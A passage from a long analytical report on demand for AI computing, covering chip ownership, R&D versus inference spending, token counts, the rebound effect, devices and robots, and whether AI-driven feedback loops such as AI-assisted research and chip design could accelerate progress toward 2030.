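Whether the method saves any traffic depends on the device. A small model with 10 million weights of two bytes each takes 20 megabytes to send, far less than the 43 gigabytes a camera might record in a day. A thermometer that takes a reading every minute produces only about one megabyte a year, so a single update would be as large as 19 years of its readings, and sending the readings would use less traffic. The method is impractical for large models. Beam has 501 billion weights, or about a terabyte at two bytes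 each, and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need more than four days to send them back once.

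## What drives demand for AI computing

Connected devices have added little to the training of general AI models, but running AI on their data could still drive the growth of AI. A model that examines a security camera's pictures around the clock needs computing power even if nobody trains on the footage. With enough such cameras, connected devices could account for the largest share of AI chip use. So far, most traceable demand comes from chatbots, coding agents, the systems that choose ads and posts, and AI developers' own research.

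### Owners and users of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls such companies hyperscalers, after the size of their data centers. They rent much of their capacity to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, own very little of the hardware they use.

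Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. To convert other chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's, so a Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s.

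| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share would then be 38% or 51%, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably below half.

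The rest is harder to trace. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use its Gemini models. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its AI chips in mid-2025 for recommender systems, the models that choose posts and ads for Instagram and Facebook. Other possible sources of demand, according to Epoch AI, include smaller language-model developers, image and sound generation, biology and robotics. Only robotics has much to do with connected devices, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate its share. Recommender systems serve billions of devices, but these are mainly phones and computers with a person looking at the screen.

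### Training, experiments and inference

AI developers use their chips for research, inference, and the final training runs that produce released models. Research includes trial runs, generating synthetic data, and training models that never go on sale. Final training runs account for a small part of computing spending, but they get the most attention, partly because outsiders can estimate their size.

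Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' computing budgets for research and development (R&D) with the cost of the final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their budgets when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For most models, Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final run from its computation:

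cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program reaches. For ordinary training, Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilization, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and a chip with the same peak speed as an H100, 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million.

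| Company | R&D computing (millions of dollars) | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 216 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. All three shares have wide error margins, but final training runs would still be a minority of R&D spending even if the estimates were off by a factor of two.

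Inference now accounts for about as much demand for computing as R&D. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D in 2025 (60%) and about $2.7 billion on computing for inference (40%). The inference estimate assumes that everything Anthropic spent on delivering its service went to computing.

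If final training runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025, they used about 5% of its total computing. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute therefore describes a small part of the demand for chips. A company can need many more chips without training a larger model if it runs more experiments or has more customers.

R&D and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning at Xiaomi, for example, running and grading the model's attempts took more computation than adjusting its weights. Developers also run inference when they use their own products for research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

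### Growth in chips, spending and revenue

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Some buyers' spending is growing faster than the market. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending grows 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

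Revenue is better evidence of customer demand for AI than developers' spending, which investors may be funding. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is the current monthly rate times twelve, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it rose smoothly, customers paid about $4.4 billion in those three months. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent around $3 billion on computing in that period, so revenue could have covered the computing bill, though not necessarily salaries and other costs as well. Epoch AI attributes the surge in demand for leading language models particularly to coding and other work by agents.

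Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Xinhua attributes the growth to companies' demand for AI, though the cloud business also sells ordinary storage and computing. Nvidia's data-center revenue also more than doubled in the year to July 2026.

### What token counts measure

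Companies also report how many tokens their models process. Google's products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026, according to the company's *I/O 2026* (2026). Other developers can build Google's models into their own software through an application programming interface (API). Traffic through this API rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

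Doubao, a model from TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, is used even more heavily. It processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). OpenAI processed 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, a newsletter article from the Shanghai university SUFE, but that figure is too old to compare with the others.

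| Provider | Date | Tokens a day (trillions) | Growth in the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | June 2026 | 180 | more than 10-fold |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 103 | 6.7-fold |
| Google, API only | third quarter of 2026 | 46 | 4.6-fold |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 8.6 | – |

In May 2026 Google's API handled about 19 billion tokens a minute. If Google's reported total includes API traffic, that was roughly a quarter of it, and most of the company's tokens would come from its own products. API traffic grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of people using the Gemini app each month grew by only 54%, from 650 million to a billion, so new consumers can't explain most of the growth in API traffic. New business customers and heavier use by existing customers probably explain it better.

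The president of ByteDance's cloud business attributed Doubao's growth mainly to AI video and agents, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026). Agents can use many tokens because they reread their earlier work as they go. For example, an agent might take 50 steps, adding 2,000 tokens to the record of its work at each step and rereading the whole record every time. The finished record would have 100,000 tokens, but the model would have processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million.

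However, token counts are a poor measure of computing power. A large model may need a hundred times as much computation per token as a small one, and a system can save intermediate results so that rereading text takes much less computation than reading it the first time. Doubao's lead over Google in tokens therefore doesn't show that ByteDance uses more chips. The growth rates are more informative, but they can also mislead if customers move to smaller models.

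### The rebound effect

Computing gets cheaper every year, yet buyers spend more on it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a "Classic Jevons Paradox", after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 he argued that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption, because cheap steam power had many new uses. The extra use that results from lower prices or greater efficiency is called the rebound effect, and it can be smaller or larger than the original saving.

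Spending is price times quantity. If the price of a calculation halves and people do 50% more calculations, they spend 25% less. If they do three times as many, they spend 50% more. For AI chips, the quantity of computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, while the price of a unit has fallen by a factor of 1.49:

growth in spending = 2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7

Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $38.5 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. By these estimates, spending grew by a factor of 1.56, which is reasonably close to 1.7.

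It is tempting to conclude that buyers respond strongly to lower prices. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1% and nothing else changes. If nothing but the price had changed, the elasticity would be:

elasticity = ln 2.5 / ln 1.49 ≈ 2.3

Any value above 1 means that a lower price raises total spending. But the value differs substantially from year to year, which suggests that 2.3 does not describe how buyers respond to prices. The spending figures below are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

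| Year | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.8 |

Falling prices do not seem to be the main cause of the growth in spending. Spending tripled in 2024, when a dollar bought only 23% more performance than the year before, and grew much more slowly in 2025, when a dollar bought 91% more. Epoch AI's coverage of several smaller chipmakers starts only in 2024, but spending on the Nvidia chips it lists by name followed almost the same pattern, growing 3.2-fold in 2024 and 1.6-fold in 2025.

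The calculation fails because other things changed too. Models got better, so an hour of computing became worth more to the people who used them. A coding agent that finishes a day's work is worth paying for even if its chips cost the same as last year's. Investors also provided more money, and buyers could purchase only as many chips as factories made. The sales data fit an elasticity of either 1 or 0.5. At 1, cheaper chips would explain a factor of 1.49 of the yearly growth in quantity, and the other changes would explain the remaining factor of 1.7. At 0.5, cheaper chips would explain only a factor of 1.2.

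The rental market gives better evidence that demand itself has risen. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, while the largest AI developers were renting far more GPUs. Higher prices don't normally lead people to buy more, so they must have wanted more at any given price. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI researchers also found token demand growing much faster than supply. Axios is right about the pattern, but better models probably explain much of it.

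### A billion cameras

Nobody has measured how much AI computing all connected devices use. As a hypothetical example, if a billion security cameras each sent one picture a second to an AI model, the model would have to process a billion pictures a second.

A small image-recognition model needs about 10^10 operations for each picture. A large multimodal model, which handles pictures and text, might turn the picture into 500 tokens and use 10 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, that comes to 500 × 10^10 × 2, or 10^13 operations. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but real programs reach perhaps a quarter of that. The last row assumes a quarter of peak speed and a rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

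| | Small model | Large multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per picture | 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Operations a second for a billion cameras | 10^19 | 10^22 |
| H100s at full use | 10,000 | 10 million |
| H100s at a quarter of peak speed | 40,000 | 40 million |
| Rent per camera per year | $0.70 | $700 |

With the small model, analyzing footage from a billion cameras would take between 0.6% and 2.3% of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. With the large one, it would take between half and twice all the AI computing power sold by then. Demand grows in proportion to the number of cameras, but the choice of model matters much more, since switching from the small model to the large one multiplies demand by a thousand.

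A shop might pay 70 cents a year to know when someone is at the back door, but hardly anyone would pay $700 to have a large model monitor an empty corridor. A sensible system would use the small model to screen every picture and send only the few that seem unusual to the large one. If one picture in a thousand were sent on, the large model would add another 10^19 operations a second, bringing the total to only 20,000 H100s at full use. Better filtering would therefore remove most of the demand that would come from running the large model on every picture.

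Cheaper chips, however, could create demand from devices much as Jevons described, but it would come from uses that aren't worth their cost today. If the computing power a dollar buys kept growing 49% a year, the $700 would fall to $7 in about eleven and a half years, and many more owners might decide to have a large model process everything.

### Running models on the device

Some of this computing would happen outside data centers. The small model needs 10^10 operations a second for one camera, a hundred-thousandth of an H100's peak, so a modest processor inside the camera can run it. The owner then avoids sending video over the network, keeps the pictures private and still gets alerts when the connection fails. Edge computing also avoids delays. A car on a highway travels about 3 meters in a tenth of a second, so its braking can't depend on a reply from a distant data center.

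Memory limits what a device can run. A vision model with 25 million weights of 8 bits needs 25 megabytes, which fits into cheap hardware. A language model with 10 billion weights needs 5 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, and the processor has to read all of them for every token it generates. If the device's memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the model can generate at most 10 tokens a second. That speed is usable in a phone or a car, but the hardware is far too expensive and uses far too much power for a battery-powered sensor.

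AI on devices therefore needs many cheap chips more than it needs chips like the H100. So far, fewer than 1% of connected devices have a dedicated AI processor. Other devices can run small models on ordinary processors, so this figure understates how much AI runs on devices, but most devices can't be running it heavily. Edge computing, including personal computers, brought in only about 7.5% of Nvidia's combined edge and data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

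Network traffic is a poor guide to computing, so generative AI's 0.31% share of the data on one mobile network is not strong evidence against demand from devices. If all of Doubao's 180 trillion daily tokens were text of four bytes each, they would come to 0.72 petabytes, about a ten-thousandth of what the world's mobile networks carry in a day. A question of a few words can keep a data center's chips busy for minutes, while a film uses a lot of network capacity and hardly any AI. The 0.31% share does suggest that few people or machines on that network were streaming video to AI models, which is the kind of use the camera example assumes.

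### Coding agents now, robots later

Revenue is currently growing fastest at companies that sell language models and coding agents, and these companies are taking a rising share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Agents can also add demand faster than connected devices can, because a company can start a thousand agents in an afternoon without installing anything.

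People who expect robots and vehicles to drive the next phase can accept all of this. They argue that software alone still can't do most physical work, so a machine that could do it would open a much larger market. This argument fits Masayoshi Son's recent interest in robotics. Unlike a camera in an empty corridor, a working robot runs its model constantly and does jobs that people already pay for.

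By a rough estimate, a robot that runs a model with 7 billion weights and processes 100 tokens ten times a second would need 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10^13, operations a second. That is about 1.4% of an H100's peak, so a hundred million such robots would need 1.4 million H100s at full use, somewhat less than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Future robots may need much larger models. Each robot would also carry a chip powerful enough for its busiest moments, and the chip would be idle for much of the day, so manufacturers would sell more computing power than the robots used on average.

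Even a very successful robot industry might therefore need fewer chips to run its robots than language models need today, unless the robots' models grew much larger. Training those models and simulating environments for robots to practice in could require more chips. Robots and vehicles do not yet seem to be taking over from data centers as the main source of growth in demand. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's edge-computing revenue was up 27% from a year earlier, less than a quarter of the growth rate in its data-center business.

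## Whether the trends feed back on one another

Spending on chips, the computing power they provide and the abilities of AI models are all growing fast. In the strong version of the forecast, they grow fast because each speeds up the others. But several trends can combine into a faster one without any feedback between them, and the two cases are easy to confuse.

### Fast growth without feedback

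When independent exponentials multiply, their growth rates add. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure called effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. It is the factor by which a developer using the old algorithms would have had to scale up an older model's training to match a newer one. Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which is within the range given by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. After t years, effective compute has grown by a factor of:

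5^t × 3^t = 15^t

The natural logarithms of 5 and 3 are 1.61 and 1.10, which add up to 2.71, so effective compute doubles every 3.1 months. That doubling time is very short, but it is the same in the tenth year as in the first. Growth in a product like this accelerates only if at least one of the growth rates rises.

The sum of several exponential trends can curve upward on a logarithmic chart even if the trends don't feed back on one another. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, their total grows 6.75-fold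 in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

### A model of research with feedback

Economists often describe technological progress with a simple formula. If A is the level of a technology and R is the research effort that goes into it, then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 52%. With β = 0.4, each doubling of the technology lowers the growth rate by 24% if effort stays the same.

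As long as people do the research, R grows at a rate n that doesn't depend on A. The growth of A then becomes exponential, settling at a rate of λn/β. In Bloom and colleagues' data on chips, research effort grew about 6.7% a year and transistor counts grew 35%. This puts λ/β at about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of the transistor count.

The result changes if AI does the research and R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ/β is above 1 and falls if the ratio is below 1. The table shows one case of each, and in both the first doubling takes 12 months.

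| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (ratio 1.5) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 (ratio 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite after 7.7 years, which is physically impossible, so the formula must stop working before then. In the other case, the technology still improves a thousandfold in 20 years, so a feedback loop can be real and useful even if it fades.

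### Revenue that pays for chips

Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips to train and run better models. Good evidence supports each of these links. For example, Anthropic's customers seem to have paid enough in early 2026 to cover the company's computing bill.

There is much less evidence that the loop accelerates. Growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has slowed since 2023. If revenue were accelerating this growth, the rate should have risen. Revenue may well have kept the rate from falling further, but investors' money also helped, and nobody can tell from sales figures how fast growth would have been without either.

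The loop is also slow. A company can't turn extra revenue into computing power until there is a data center to house the chips, and one that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. A sudden jump in revenue therefore mostly raises prices at first, as it did in the market for rented GPUs.

### AI that designs chips

AI already helps design the chips it runs on. The best-known case is AlphaChip, Google's system for floorplanning, which means deciding where a chip's large blocks should go. It places blocks one at a time and learns by trial and error, using a score that rewards short wires and penalizes crowding. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

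Other researchers disputed this result for years. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the method from the published description and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a much older technique based on random changes, generally did better. Google's team replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had skipped the stage in which the system trains on earlier chips, and had used far less computing power. Both sides have a point, because a fair test should include the training the method needs, but outsiders can't repeat the original experiment while Google's chip designs are secret.

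Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its own chips, which is good evidence that it works but weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives. Even by Google's figures, the benefit is modest. Wires on the Trillium chip were about 6% shorter than in human layouts, which does not make the chip faster by the same percentage.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, covers more of the loop. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the next round starts from the best versions. AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It also sped up a key piece of software by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AI thus improved the training of AI, but the usual growth in price-performance produces a 1% saving in only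 about nine days.

Investors expect more from the next systems. AlphaChip's lead researchers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate all of chip design, and the company raised $300 million in early 2026. The idea is attractive because the historical ratio for transistor research is about 5, so it could stay above 1 even after steep losses. But the industry behind that ratio also built new factories and machines for every generation of chips. AI that replaced only the designers would leave the manufacturing process unchanged, and there is no sign so far that AI has sped up the growth of chip price-performance.

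### AI that improves algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, which is too wide to reveal acceleration, since the yearly gain could rise from 2.5-fold to 6-fold and still fall within it.

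The meaning of these estimates is also uncertain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency since 2012 by removing known improvements from small models one by one. This explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore comes from using more compute, and would slow if compute stopped growing.

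AI now does a lot of the work of developing algorithms. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June their total running time was less than the staff's working time. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that rate on the most recent segment of a trend line whose slope can change at certain dates.

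That rate can't last, because another year of it would multiply usage 4,096-fold, to about $2.5 million a day for the median researcher. Usage also measures what goes into research rather than what comes out, so an agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method. The rapid rise does show that researchers find the agents worth using.

Success rates come closer to measuring output. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models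 to customers. OpenAI adds that high-level planning is still a minimal share of what agents produce, so people still choose the direction.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

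The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's composite index of model performance. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

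METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% estimate means AI assistance raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level and other causes accounted for the rest of the increase.

Readers can't check the most important step, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it had little reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

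Among public models, the best score on Epoch AI's own index has risen in a straight line, without accelerating, since the first reasoning models of September 2024. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration appears only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. That is plausible, since the company's researchers use those models first, but it means that the case for a recent acceleration depends heavily on one company's figures.

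The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether progress had sped up, and the three measures that showed a speedup were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Much of AI research is programming, so this unevenness weakens the case for the software loop less than it would weaken a claim about AI in general. However, research also involves choosing what to work on, which this reasoning does not cover.

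### What time horizons show

METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on largely software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

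A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* found the same rate using METR's previous update in 2026, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Horizons therefore began to grow much faster at some point after 2023, but the doubling time doesn't appear to have shortened again during 2026, which looks more like a single increase in the growth rate than a continuous acceleration. The article attributed the increase to reinforcement learning and expected growth to slow once that kind of training took up a large part of developers' compute, but growth had not slowed by November.

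The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the estimate.

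METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, asking models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI that can spend 27 hours writing a program but can't judge which program is worth writing will still depend on people, so the feedback loop can't run faster than people can direct it.

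### The data flywheel

In the popular forecast, the feedback loop depends on data. People use a product, their use produces data, the data improves the product, and more people use it. Companies call this the data flywheel. DeepSeek does this on a small scale by turning failed tasks from its staff and partners into training material.

The feedback loop between better models and more data is limited by diminishing returns. Suppose a model's avoidable error falls as D^(−0.366), where D is the amount of data and the exponent is the corrected Chinchilla value for text. For the percentage growth rate of data to keep rising, each 1% cut in error would have to increase the inflow of new data by more than 1/0.366, or about 2.7%. A young product with few users might achieve this for a while, but a product that most people already have can't.

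In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues studied Amazon's forecasts of weekly sales. A longer history for a product improved its forecast, with diminishing returns, but data on more products made almost no difference. Similarly, readings from a second million thermostats may add little to what a company learned from the first million.

If data improved devices enough to increase sales, the number of devices should grow faster each year, but analysts report steady growth at best and forecast a slowdown. The feedback loop is more convincing for robotaxis, where additional cars encounter rare situations and a safer service can attract more passengers. Even there, Waymo's published results used driving by its own paid staff, so the company started the loop by paying for driving rather than relying on customers.

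### Three loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains how these loops might combine. The three researchers work at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories to produce more chips.

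The loops differ mainly in how long each cycle takes. A developer can use a better algorithm at once, or within months if it requires training a new model. A better chip has to go through design, testing and manufacturing first, and a new factory takes years to build. If each cycle brought a 20% improvement, a loop with a three-month cycle would double its output in a year. Output would grow by 9.5% a year with a two-year cycle and 6.3% with a three-year cycle.

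The software loop could start first because it needs no new factories. The slower loops, which improve chips and produce more of them, could still increase computing power if software progress faded, but only once machines could do most of the physical work. All of this assumes AI that can replace human researchers and, for chip production, human workers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* also starts by assuming a digital worker of this kind and doesn't assess when one will exist.

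### Experiments as the bottleneck

The software loop depends on compute as well as ideas, because researchers have to test an idea by training models with it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Even a million AI systems working as researchers might have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

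The model above can include this objection. Let research effort depend equally on labor L and computing power K:

R = L^0.5 × K^0.5

If AI increases only labor and computing power (K) stays fixed, the exponent on A that comes from labor is half as large. The ratio in the table's accelerating case then drops from 1.5 to an effective 0.75, and growth fades. But if computing power grows at a steady rate k, technology in this example settles at a growth rate of 3k, compared with 0.75k with constant human labor and no AI labor. A feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress forever can therefore still make it four times as fast and sustain that pace. A one-time doubling of the pace, like the one METR found at Anthropic, is as consistent with this outcome as with an explosion.

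How well labor can replace compute is an open question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines it using data from four AI developers for 2014 to 2024. Labor and compute were good substitutes in one version of the analysis, but in a version that accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, more labor was of little use without more compute. Data from four companies isn't enough to determine which version is right.

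Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubled pace at Anthropic already rules out the strictest version of the objection. AI had increased the company's research labor, growth in compute had not sped up, and progress got faster anyway. By Amdahl's law, if AI alone made research 1.7 times as fast, the part that it can't speed up took at most 59% of the original time. That part could still limit progress soon afterward, and Davidson considers later bottlenecks plausible.

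Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the question by looking at how much code Anthropic's staff produce. If everything except coding were a strict bottleneck and coding took half of their time, even instant coding could only double their output. A bigger increase means either that they can replace some of the other work with code, for example by trying more ideas, or that much of the new code isn't worth having. This is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

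Supporters also reply that AI can design smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early and make fewer mistakes in the rest. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. These replies are reasonable for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not for improvements like the transformer, whose full value shows only at a large scale.

OpenAI's use of its own chips suggests that compute is scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its newest model, Astra, for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI, other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so its researchers evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

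### The loop with the best evidence

AI research by AI is the best supported of the four loops as a source of acceleration. Agents do a growing share of the work, and METR found faster progress that growth in training compute doesn't explain. The evidence that the pace will keep rising is thin. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts the equivalent of λ/β for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That range includes both columns of the table. Davidson wrote after METR's assessment that it "still could go either way".

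The links in the revenue loop are better documented, but the loop mostly sustains growth that is already under way. Using AI to design chips works, but the gains so far are small. The data flywheel is the weakest of the four loops for general AI, and the only one in which household devices have an obvious role.

Device data could become more important if AI research moves into work that computers can't check. An AI that designs a new chip manufacturing process has to learn whether real wafers come out right, and a robot that builds a factory has to detect loose bolts. Instruments in factories and laboratories would then be part of the chip-technology and chip-production loops.

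## Which trends can continue to 2030 and beyond

The feedback loops described above all depend on computing power, and adding more requires power lines, memory factories and a great deal of money. These take much longer to put in place than software takes to spread, so they will largely determine how long AI's inputs can keep growing at their present pace.

### The 2024 study and what happened next

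In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow on its own. Because the inputs were uncertain, it gave each a range and sampled from the ranges at random. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get 10% to 40% of the available chips or power. Latency in the table means the unavoidable delay in passing results between chips.

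| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
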